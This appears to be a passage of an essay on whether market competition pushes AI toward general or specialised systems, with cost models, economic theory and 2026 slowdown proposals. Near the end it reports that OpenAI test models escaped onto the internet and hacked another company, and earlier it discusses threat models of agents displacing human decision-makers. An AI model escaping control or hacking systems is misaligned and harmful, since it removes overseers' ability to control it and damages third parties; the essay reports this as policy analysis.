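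Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that human intelligence is specialised. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. People find walking easier than chess because their ancestors' survival depended on walking and not on chess. This is part of Moravec's paradox. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that anyone who argues this is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He regards the brain as extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

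Both sides may be right, since they use different standards. The dispute matters little for the labour market, because a machine that could do most paid work would replace a great many workers even if paid work is a tiny fraction of all possible problems. But the paper's argument gives firms a reason to look beyond human abilities, since a system that copies people may miss useful things that people do badly.

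### The "no free lunch" theorem

The most mathematical part of the paper's case is a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for a good answer by trying one option after another, without trying any option twice. Let *f* be a problem, meaning a rule that gives every option a score. Let *a* be the algorithm, *m* the number of options it tries, and *d* the list of scores it finds. Wolpert and Macready proved that the sum

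Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*), taken over every possible *f*,

is the same for every algorithm *a*. If all problems are equally likely, no algorithm does better on average than any other. Even picking options at random is as good as the cleverest search.

For example, suppose that each of eight closed boxes in a row may contain a coin, and that all 256 arrangements are equally likely. No way of choosing the next box beats any other, because the open boxes reveal nothing about the closed ones. Now suppose that the coins always lie next to each other. Someone who finds a coin and then tries the neighbouring boxes will do better than someone who opens boxes at random, but only because the arrangements now have a pattern.

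Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to make a fair objection to definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They also use it to argue that specialists win, which is much harder to support. The theorem averages over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern, and nobody pays for help with those. The problems people pay for have a lot in common. A contract, a complaint and a repair manual use the same grammar, and planning a delivery and planning an operation both involve putting steps in order. One algorithm could beat its rivals on every paid task and still have only an average score across all possible problems, because it would lose on the ones without a pattern.

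The theorem doesn't favour specialists over generalists either. A specialised algorithm has the same average performance over all problems as any other. Its advantage has to come from fitting the problems it is used on, and a general model can fit a large family of related problems in the same way.

The paper presents its argument about energy as a restatement of the theorem, but it is a separate argument. If a developer divides a fixed amount of effort among more and more tasks, the amount for each one approaches zero. This would be decisive if training on one task never helped with another. But suppose each of 100 tasks takes ten units of training, and eight of those units teach skills that every task requires, such as reading English. Training 100 separate systems from scratch would take 1,000 units. A single system could learn the shared skills once, in eight units, and then take two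 more units for each task, for a total of 208.

Training on several tasks can help when they share structure, a point conceded in the paper. It can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer, when the tasks compete for the model's capacity or require conflicting changes to it during training. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the tasks and can't be determined from the theorem. Specialised systems can also avoid learning the common part separately if they all start from the same general model, so the example supports shared training but doesn't show that the final product must be general.

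### General in learning, specialised in use

Goldfeder and colleagues want to build something less narrow than their paper's title suggests. They call it "superhuman adaptable intelligence" and define it as intelligence that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. They refuse to call such a system general. But if generality includes the tasks that someone can quickly adapt a system to do, this one would be about as general as a system could be.

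Drexler's theory is similar. Each service is specialised, but the ability to develop services is general. Under both theories, firms still need general ability in the process that makes the product, though not in the product the customer uses.

This leaves a smaller disagreement about how specialised the finished systems will be, and much of it depends on how much time, money and data it takes to adapt a system to a new task. If a developer can produce a specialist for an unusual insurance claim in two minutes for a few pence, the firm handling the claim will hardly notice whether it is using one general system or a new specialist for every claim. If adaptation takes a month and 10,000 examples, specialists will exist only for common claims, and people will handle the rest. Drexler's theory dates from 2019, before it was clear how easily firms could adapt one general model to many tasks,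 and it largely leaves this possibility out.

### Who combines the services?

Many valuable goals are open-ended. A business has to find customers, set prices, deal with a flooded factory and decide whether to leave a declining market, and nobody can list all these tasks in advance. Ngo argues that open-ended goals favour a system that can combine services by itself. The system would need a broad understanding of the world to choose the right services for a new problem, and it would have to work over long periods because a business plan may take years to succeed or fail.

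Like Gwern, Ngo expects competition to remove people from the process, even a chief executive who can't improve on the AI systems' advice. The separate systems would merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler answers that combining services is just another service and doesn't need a goal of its own. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, he compares the arrangement to a large human project. No single person understands every part of a spacecraft, yet organisations have sent people to the Moon. With AI, competing systems would propose plans, and people would choose among them with advice from other systems. Specialised systems would then carry out the parts, each with its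 own budget and limits, and people would use the results to revise the plan. Drexler points out in *The Platform* that even a plan that would take decades to carry out takes only a limited time to write. People would compare such plans and discard most of them.

He also denies that competition would force people to give up the final choice. A system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options instead. Strategy depends more on quality than on speed, and a strategy can include fast responses that people have approved beforehand. American nuclear planners, for example, spend years revising plans for a response that would begin almost at once.

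Amdahl's law supports him for large decisions. If directors take a day to choose a plan that takes three months to carry out, removing them would save only about 1% of the time. Better software wouldn't change this much, because construction and customers' decisions would still take time. Medical research is a harder case. McCluskey guessed that having people check each part of a search for a cancer cure might take hours or months longer than leaving the work to an agent. He doubted that this delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but he thought it came close enough to be unsettling.

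Drexler's answer is a stronger argument that humans will keep authority than that systems will stay specialised. A service that can write a good plan for any business, or combine other services to deal with any surprise, has to understand a very wide range of work, so it would be highly general even if it never acted without permission. A company also makes thousands of smaller decisions about prices, stock and staff for every strategic one. Drexler allows machines to make these when speed matters, so the directors might choose the strategy once a year while software ran nearly everything else. He expects directors to keep the choice of strategy unless more powerful people lose trust in them and remove them, which shareholders might do if a rival without human directors made more money.

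## The case for a general model behind specialised products

Drexler's 2019 theory left out how developers would pay for so many services. They can train one general model and adapt it to each job instead of training each service from scratch. On this view, competition makes the expensive part of an AI system general because many products can share it, while the products stay specialised because each customer has particular work to do.

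Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *The future of AI is already written*, made this argument to Drexler's readers in 2023. He had understood Drexler's theory to mean that automation would spread task by task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. For each one, somebody would train a new model with as little computing as the task allowed. Barnett thought this might have made sense in 2018, when most training budgets were tiny, but would be extremely wasteful once a good model took 10²⁵ operations to train. He didn't blame Drexler, whose report came out just before OpenAI's GPT-2 and months after researchers began to fine-tune language models widely.

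Drexler revisited his theory the same year and accepted part of this. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He also partly withdrew his argument that putting every ability inside one agent would only hide the complexity, since language models had shown how one system could hold a great many abilities. He thought this weakened the argument significantly but not decisively. He used the phrase "generality facilitates specialization" to describe how developers were still adapting general models to particular jobs, with further training or written instructions, because the results were better, cheaper and more reliable.

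Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than a group of focused ones. But he expected the most versatile services to work out what people want and coordinate other models for them, and so to work much like general agents. Customers would then deal with a general service and not see the specialised models it uses. Barnett's arrangement is the reverse, with customers using specialised products built on a general model. A company could combine the two by offering a general assistant that calls on specialised models, all derived from one general model.

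### When sharing is cheaper

Suppose there are *n* tasks to automate and a separate model for each costs *s*. The total is *n* × *s*. A general model costs *G* once, plus *a* to adapt it to each task, so the total is *G* + *n* × *a*. The general model is cheaper when

*n* > *G* / (*s* − *a*).

The denominator is the saving on each task, and *n* is the number of tasks needed to repay *G*. If adapting the general model costs at least as much as starting from scratch, as it would for a thermostat, there is no saving to repay *G*.

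Barnett illustrated the idea with deliberately enormous numbers. In his example, building a separate model costs $1 trillion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. Each adaptation saves $999 billion over building a separate model, so the two approaches break even at a single task. For two tasks, separate models would cost $2 trillion and the general model $1.001 trillion. For a hundred tasks, they would cost $100 trillion and about $1.1 trillion.

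A general model would also change when tasks are automated. A society that had to spend $1 trillion on each task would automate the most profitable ones first and wait for economic growth to pay for the rest. With a general model, it would automate almost nothing until it had spent the $999 billion, and then almost everything very quickly. Barnett pointed out that this is one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson predicted. Barnett wasn't sure how sudden the change would be, because generality comes in degrees. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3. He guessed that a model able to automate almost everything would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one barely able to automate a few valuable tasks.

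Barnett assumes that one task needs nearly as much training as all of them together, which may make the general model look better than it is. The assumption could be true of running a company, but it is hard to believe of sorting post. If a general model costs $100 million, each adaptation of it $1 million and each separate model $10 million, the general model becomes cheaper only at 12 tasks, when it costs $112 million in total and the separate models cost $120 million. At 11 tasks the separate models are still slightly cheaper, at $110 million against $111 million.

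Twelve tasks is a small number. Even if the general model cost $10 billion and nothing else changed, it would need only 1,112 tasks to break even, and a large economy has far more than that. But training is only part of the total cost, which is a difficulty for the general model.

### Running costs and distillation

Suppose the general model's larger size adds one cent to the cost of each use. At a billion uses a year, it costs an extra $10 million a year to run. Adapting it instead of building a separate model saved $9 million once, so the separate model becomes cheaper overall in under 11 months. At a million uses a year, the extra running cost is $10,000, and the saving would cover it for 900 years.

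So the general model is the better choice for rare tasks, and a specialised one is better for very common tasks that stay the same. Barnett also gave running costs as the reason to expect any specialised systems. He thought a chief executive's job might benefit from so much general ability that nobody would want to trim the model, whereas a translation service could probably do acceptable work with far less computing.

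Distillation gives the developer a third option. Suppose that distilling the adapted model into a smaller one adds $1 million to the cost of adaptation and brings the extra running cost down from one cent to a tenth of a cent:

| Approach | Cost to build | Extra cost per use | First-year total, 1 million uses | First-year total, 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | $10 million | none | $10 million | $10 million |
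| Adapted general model | $1 million | 1 cent | $1.01 million | $11 million |
| Distilled model | $2 million | 0.1 cent | about $2 million | $3 million |

With these figures, the adapted general model is cheapest up to about 111 million uses, the distilled model is cheapest from there to about 8 billion, and the separate model is cheapest beyond that. Distillation is therefore the cheapest option for most of the tasks on which separate training would otherwise have been cheapest.

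Separate training makes sense only for the few tasks with enormous use, and for tasks where a general model's outputs would not help train a specialised one. A model distilled from a general one may perform worse than the original, especially on unusual cases missing from its training examples. But in his reassessment, Drexler cited research from 2023 in which much smaller models, distilled for particular tasks, outperformed large language models.

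A translation model distilled from a general model is a narrow product, and its owner can run it without the general model. But the owner needed a general model to make it, and will probably need another to make the next version. Barnett noticed that a fault in the general model can carry over to every product made from it. If companies each trained their own models instead, the faults would differ from one product to the next.

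### Motors and microchips

Economists studied this pattern long before language models. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe technologies, such as the steam engine and the microchip, that many industries use and that keep improving. Their definition also requires that improvements in the shared technology make it more worthwhile for those industries to invent things of their own, and that those inventions make it more worthwhile to improve the shared technology.

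Their most relevant example is the clock. Mechanical clocks need gears, which vary in size and number of teeth, so no factory could mass-produce one standard gear for everybody. A digital clock can use a chain of identical circuits called flip-flops, each of which halves the frequency of a signal. The same flip-flops work in a computer. Replacing mechanical parts this way often takes many more steps and uses components very inefficiently. But manufacturers made so many standard circuits, and learned so much from making them, that the circuits became cheaper than purpose-built parts. The price of a kilobit of memory fell from over $4 in the early 1970s to less than a cent about two decades later.

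A general model may also win a task it is badly suited to if its price falls quickly enough. The running-cost example assumed that the extra cost per use would stay at one cent. If it fell to a hundredth of a cent, the same billion uses would cost an extra $100,000 a year, and hardly anyone would spend $10 million to avoid that.

Electric motors had a different history. They supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power installed in American manufacturing in 1900 and over 80% by 1930. A steam engine had driven a whole factory through shafts and belts, so owners had to put the machines that needed most power close to it. Electricity let them put small motors wherever they needed them and rearrange the building around the work. The large productivity gains came from this redesign as well as from cheaper power. The shared technology was electric power, but people used it through many small motors,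 which is closer to distillation than to one big model serving everybody.

Both examples also show that "general purpose" has a narrower meaning in economics than generality does in AI. A flip-flop does one thing, and it is general only because almost every industry has a use for it. A program that only turned speech into text could qualify as a general-purpose technology. The theory explains why competitors come to share an expensive component, but it doesn't predict that the component will be able to do most jobs.

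Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's mathematical model explains how the shared technology and its uses push each other forward. A firm that uses the technology chooses its own level of inventiveness, *T*, to maximise

π(*w*, *z*, *T*) − *C*(*T*),

where π is what the firm earns from its invention before paying for research, *w* is the price of the shared technology, *z* is its quality and *C* is the cost of the firm's research. The key assumption is that ∂²π/∂*z*∂*T* > 0, which means that a better shared technology raises the return on the firm's own research. When the quality of chips rises, computer makers spend more on design. Better computers then sell more chips, and the chip maker has a reason to improve them again.

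The model also implies that a market will put too little into this process. Suppose an improvement to a general AI model would cost $10 million and be worth $1 million to each of 20 trades, or $20 million in total. If the developer can collect only 40% of that benefit, it will receive $8 million and decide against the improvement. It could raise its price, but then the trades would keep less of what they gain from their own inventions and would invent less. If it charged only its running cost, the trades would have the right incentive but the developer would earn nothing. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found no simple price that gives both sides enough reason to invest.

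The users also depend on each other. A law firm that pays for a better model helps hospitals that use the same model, but neither takes this into account. One large, demanding buyer can therefore greatly benefit the others. The US Defense Department is often credited with building much of the American electronics industry in the 1950s and 1960s, because it would pay for components that nobody could yet make.

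### How two firms share the work and the profit

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a game between a "generalist", which develops a model, and a "specialist", which adapts it to a trade it knows. They first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then decides how good to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. In the paper's opening example, the generalist gets 80% of the revenue. It brings the model to a performance of 21, and the specialist raises this to 25. If each point of performance earns one unit of revenue, the generalist receives 20 units and the specialist 5.

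Laufer and colleagues show that a generalist with all the bargaining power can do better by giving the specialist a share than by taking everything. Let δ be the generalist's share, and suppose that each firm's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, multiplied by *c*₀ for the generalist and *c*₁ for the specialist. Once they have agreed on δ, the generalist does best by building a performance of δ/(2*c*₀) and the specialist by adding (1 − δ)/(2*c*₁), so each firm invests more when its share is larger.

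Suppose *c*₀ = 1 and *c*₁ = 0.5, so that the specialist can improve the product for half the generalist's cost, and let one unit of revenue be $100 million. If the generalist keeps all the revenue, the specialist adds nothing. The generalist then spends $25 million on a product that earns $50 million, for a profit of $25 million. If it offers the specialist a third of the revenue instead, each firm improves the product enough to add $33 million in revenue. The product now earns $67 million. The generalist receives $44 million of that and spends $11 million, for a profit of $33 million. Apple does something similar when it lets outside developers sell iPhone apps and takes a share of what they earn.

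This only works while the specialist can improve the product more cheaply than the generalist. If *c*₁ is as high as *c*₀, a generalist that can dictate terms does best by keeping all the revenue, which leaves the specialist no reason to take part. This cost comparison is a good test of whether companies that sell AI for one trade have a future. A firm that holds a hospital's records and understands its rules can probably improve a medical product more cheaply than the model's developer can, but a firm that contributes only a well-written prompt probably can't.

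Laufer and colleagues find that in less one-sided bargains, both firms usually get a share even if their costs are very different, because either can walk away. They assume that if one does, both earn nothing. In reality, the developer could build its own medical product, which would weaken the specialist's position, and the specialist could go to another developer, which would strengthen it. Which option matters more depends on how many good general models there are.

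The game can include any number of trades, and specialists then behave in three ways. "Contributors" improve the model before selling it, as Cursor has done for programmers and Harvey for lawyers. "Free-riders" sell the general model as it is, and "abstainers" leave it alone. Laufer and colleagues can often tell which a firm will be from two facts about the unimproved model:

- **Would the specialist's share of the revenue cover its costs if it did no further work?** If so, it will enter the market.
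- **Would a little extra work earn it more than the work costs?** If so, and it can already cover its costs, it will contribute. If not, it will free-ride.

A specialist that answers no to both questions will not contribute. The hard case is a trade where using the model as it is would lose money but improving it would be profitable. A bank, for example, might have to spend heavily on security and legal checks before it could use any AI model for loans. It will contribute only if enough further work on the model would eventually earn back those costs.

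As the general model improves, a trade can move from one group to another. Better performance may turn abstainers into contributors by making a once hopeless product worth finishing. If the model becomes so good that extra work adds little, contributors may become free-riders, and their customers could reasonably question whether the specialist is worth paying for.

The firms also have to decide who pays the running costs. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) extend the game to cover this in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. They note that a developer that releases its model openly passes these costs to the specialists who run it, but can no longer charge for each use. They find that developers generally prefer to keep a model closed as its performance rises, because a good enough model earns money without anyone else improving it.

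### Who pays for the general model?

Somebody must pay for a general model before it can be shared cheaply. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) find large economies of scale and scope in this market. Economies of scale lower the cost of each use. A $100 million model adds ten cents to each use over a billion uses, but only one cent over ten billion. Economies of scope lower the cost of each new task. In the earlier example, a firm that already owns the general model can enter another trade for $1 million, while a newcomer needs $10 million for a separate model. Both effects help the largest supplier, so Korinek and Vipra think the market may become more concentrated.

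Barnett expected the same result. He argued that only a few firms could afford to train the best general models, and that a firm with a hundredth of the leader's training computation would have almost no customers.

Competition was fierce, though, when Korinek and Vipra were writing in November 2024. In September 2023 they had described a market that GPT-4 led by a wide margin. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a ranking based on users' preferences. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the top three models within 17 months. Users would prefer the leading model to the fourth-placed laboratory's only about 58% of the time.

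Products this similar compete mainly on price. Korinek and Vipra compare the market to Bertrand competition, a textbook case in which firms selling the same thing undercut each other until the price only just covers the cost of supplying one more unit. Many observers thought AI companies' prices barely covered their running costs, and Meta was giving its Llama models away. This benefits firms that build specialised products, because they get the general model for little more than it costs to run. But the developer earns nothing towards the $100 million, the pricing problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. A developer can keep going if investors cover the loss, or if its model stays better than the others long enough for it to charge more.

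The leading laboratory may not have the better product for long. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following closely. Besides distilling the leaders' models, followers read published research, copy methods the leaders have proved, and buy similar training material for less. If the estimate is right, copying roughly halves the time the leader has to sell the better product.

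How much a developer has to recover in that time depends on the cost of training, which companies usually keep secret. Anthropic released some evidence in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a statement by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that is mainly about how laboratories might slow AI development. It includes the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text before they are trained in particular skills. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

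An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed and a rental price of $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Anthropic said in early 2025 that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. So the $100 million in the earlier example is about right for a single training run of a good general model, and Barnett's $999 billion is several thousand times too high.

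The full cost of developing the model is higher, because the company also pays its researchers and runs many experiments that lead nowhere. The best models may also be more expensive. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that because the figure is for "most" models, Mythos and Fable, the company's largest, may still have used more. Developers also pay again for every new generation. As of November 2024, each of the top four laboratories had released or updated its best model in roughly the previous three months.

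The later stages of training can add a great deal of ability to the same base model. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137. OpenAI got more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks such as coding and science problems, than from better text prediction. This makes it harder to define which part of the work specialised products share, because developers can aim reinforcement learning at one trade. Some of the expensive work could therefore be specialised too, although here the gains were broad enough to raise a general index.

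Better methods are reducing the cost of a given level of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and believed that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do. Cheaper training should let more firms build general models, which counts against Barnett's prediction that there would be only a few.

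Cheaper training doesn't necessarily help general models against specialised ones, because the same methods may make both cheaper. If every training cost in the 12-task example fell by nine-tenths, the general model would cost $10 million, a separate model $1 million and an adaptation $100,000. The general model would still need 12 tasks to be cheaper to train than separate models. But it would save only $900,000 on each task, so if it cost a cent more per use, a separate model would pay for itself after 90 million uses instead of 900 million. Cheaper training therefore favours specialised models unless running costs fall as fast. Running costs have been falling quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in the 20 months after GPT-4 came out.

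A developer that earns little from its general model can also start selling the specialised products itself. Korinek and Vipra list this kind of vertical integration among their main concerns about competition. The developer already has the model, so entering each new trade costs it little, and it can keep the revenue it would otherwise share. Customers might still buy a different product for each trade, but they would buy it from the developer instead of from firms that specialise in law or medicine.

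## The case that firms and states choose the direction

Drexler expected somebody to build general agents even if customers never needed them, because many people dream of doing it. Other researchers think such motives matter much more. In their view, competition rules out wasteful products but leaves several profitable directions open, and founders' goals, investors, taxes and laws determine which one an industry takes.

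### Aims that came before customers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. Nobody was selling general AI at the time. When Google bought the company in 2014, its best-known work was a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and its founders said they wanted to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, without needing to make a financial return. It first charged developers for access to a general language model in 2020.

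The goal therefore came years before the market, so customer demand can't fully explain why general models exist. Founders who wanted to make the best translation service could have spent the same money on that.

But OpenAI's founders were already competing for influence over the technology, long before they competed for sales. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later disclosed in court, Sam Altman wrote that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Costs and customers then had a large influence on how OpenAI pursued AI. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm because it couldn't raise enough money as a charity. It also built a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube and a team of programs that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, but customers paid for language models, and it later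 closed its robotics team.

### How a market can favour the wrong technology

In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu uses a mathematical model to show how a competitive market can direct research to the wrong technologies. In the model, two technologies do similar work, such as machines that replace workers and machines that make workers more productive. A fixed number of scientists each choose to improve whichever technology is more profitable. An inventor's profit is the mark-up on each machine multiplied by the number sold, while society's gain is everything the machine adds to output, minus any harm that nobody pays for. The more profitable technology can therefore be the one that benefits society less.

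Let *R* be the socially best ratio of technology 2 to technology 1, divided by the ratio that the market produces. Acemoglu shows that

*R* = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

where μ is the mark-up over cost and τ is the unpriced harm, as a share of what the technology contributes to output. The exponent depends on σ, which measures how easily the economy can substitute one technology's workers for the other's, and δ, which measures how much past advances in a field help with the next ones. If *R* is below 1, the market has too much of technology 2.

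Medicine shows the effect of mark-ups. Acemoglu estimates that American firms price curative treatments, for people already ill, at 170% above cost and preventive ones at 46% above. If the harms don't differ, the expression in brackets is about 0.5. Applying the exponent gives an *R* of 0.43, so the best ratio of curative to preventive technology is less than half the ratio the market produces.

For automation, Acemoglu assumes equal mark-ups and looks at harm to workers. When people lose their jobs, their wages fall by about 15% on average, which he treats as pay above what their time is worth elsewhere. An employer who automates a job paying $40,000 therefore saves that amount, but frees labour worth only $34,000 to the rest of the economy. A machine that costs $36,000 is then profitable for the employer but wasteful for society. Acemoglu combines the 15% with estimates of how many jobs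 robots replace, and gets a harm of 0.07. With his estimates of σ = 1.69 and δ = 0.23, *R* is 0.93 raised to the power of about 2.8, or 0.82.

The best ratio of automation to worker-assisting technology is therefore 18% below the market's. The loss is modest, about 1% of consumption, and falls to 0.2% if only half of workers earn the extra pay. The patents behind these estimates date from 1986 to 2015, so they cover industrial machinery much better than language models. We also can't learn anything about generality from the model, because one general agent and a thousand narrow robots would both count as automation.

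Acemoglu reviews evidence that research changes direction when governments change the incentives. After American policies enlarged the market for certain vaccines and protected some manufacturers from lawsuits, clinical trials of the relevant vaccines became 2.5 times as likely. In Germany, labour reforms that weakened workers' protection were associated with a fall in automation inventions. In both cases companies still competed, but for different rewards, and the government did not have to pick a winning product.

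The value of δσ also determines whether one early push can permanently change the direction of research. If δσ were above 1, research would end up in a single technology, and the starting point would normally determine which. Acemoglu's main estimate for automation is about 0.4. At that value the economy drifts back to its old mix when a temporary subsidy ends, so a government that wanted a different mix would have to keep paying for it.

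### Why companies might imitate workers too much

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020). Automation takes tasks away from workers, but other technologies create new tasks for them. AI could do either. For example, software that tracks what each pupil finds difficult could give teachers more individual teaching to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo were most worried about "so-so" automation, in which a machine is just good enough to replace a person but only slightly cheaper. The worker loses a job, and the saving is too small to create much demand for labour elsewhere.

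They gave several reasons why companies might choose it anyway. The United States taxes wages more heavily than equipment and software. In the example above, a payroll tax of $6,000 would make it worth paying up to $46,000 for a machine to replace labour worth $34,000. A rival that kept its worker would have higher costs, so competition would lead other firms to adopt the machine. They also blamed the influence of a few large technology companies, whose businesses depend on replacing people with algorithms, and a culture in which researchers prize matching human performance.

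Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) describes a different mechanism, based on bargaining power. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. If a machine helps a nurse do things that neither could do alone, the hospital still needs the nurse, who can ask for a share of the gain. If the machine does everything the nurse does, the gain goes to its owner. The trap is that owners may also gain enough political power to stop anyone from changing this arrangement.

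Brynjolfsson thought that researchers, managers and governments all lean towards machines that imitate people. Human ability gives researchers an obvious target. Managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to redesign the work. Governments usually tax income from labour more than income from capital. He also argued that imitation misses most of the possible benefit. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics but no vaccines.

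This is a good argument for building systems that do what people can't, but not for making those systems specialised. A general model that helps a nurse with diagnosis, paperwork and translation would satisfy Brynjolfsson. Neither work shows that automation would lose its appeal under neutral taxes. Gwern's point about slow human checking would still apply.

### Powerful tools without general agents

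Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he argued that neither America nor China would win a race to AGI, because neither knows how to control it. He wanted them to build "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable systems for particular purposes. Under his proposal, governments would require developers to meet safety standards before selling a system, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. A program like AlphaFold should pass easily, but a general agent that nobody could show to be controllable would fail.

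Anthony Aguirre, another founder of the institute, drew the line more exactly in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), placing the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would remain legal. Aguirre proposed strict legal liability for developers who combine all three, and a training limit of 10²⁷ operations. That limit already looks too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than a tenth of it, according to Kaplan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A government would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, or regulate what systems can do.

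In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would be general but have little autonomy. It would build theories about the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but it would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research or to check whether another system's planned action was dangerous.

These proposals face the objection that readers raised to Barak, that turning a capable predictor into an agent takes little extra work. A rule would therefore have to cover products and their users as well as model training. Laws can distinguish between uses of a technology. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a womb, but allowed licensed research on such embryos. Governments can also make opposite decisions about a technology that works equally well in their countries. Germany closed its last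 nuclear power stations in 2023, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

### Can one company slow down alone?

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Boaz Barak, by then also at OpenAI. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that, the week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company.

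The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They didn't call for an immediate one. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter.

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since the summer. He warned that agents like those in the hacking incident could do catastrophic damage once they were more capable. He said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, but that limiting the pace of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries and eventually with China.

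Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed publicly on the same day. But according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House later backed part of the plan in an accord that recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

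Six days after the essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to make progress slower than it would have been under competition, which reduces the value of a subscription. They also cite the July letter. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. If the subscribers are right about the law, companies may slow down individually, which they say they can't do, but may not agree to slow down together, which they say they could do. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman thought companies could start without one.

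On 30 November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his five proposals:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models
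- evaluators inside the companies
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to develop its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further

Amodei still opposes a pause. Representative Greg Casar thinks this position is too weak, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Their bill would limit what companies can build, while Amodei's five rules mostly affect how fast they build it. A company could follow all five and still build only general agents. The 2026 proposals are therefore better evidence about whether rules could change the pace of development than about whether they could turn an industry towards specialised products.

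### Necessity or self-interest?

The simplest explanation for these appeals is that competition really does bind the companies. Suppose two laboratories each value both profit and safety. The numbers show how well the first laboratory does:

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory races | 2 | 4 |
| First laboratory slows down | 1 | 3 |

Each laboratory gets one unit more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each. Both would prefer to slow down together and get 3 each. A law that penalised racing by more than one unit would make both slow down, and a laboratory could sincerely ask for that law while racing as hard as it can.

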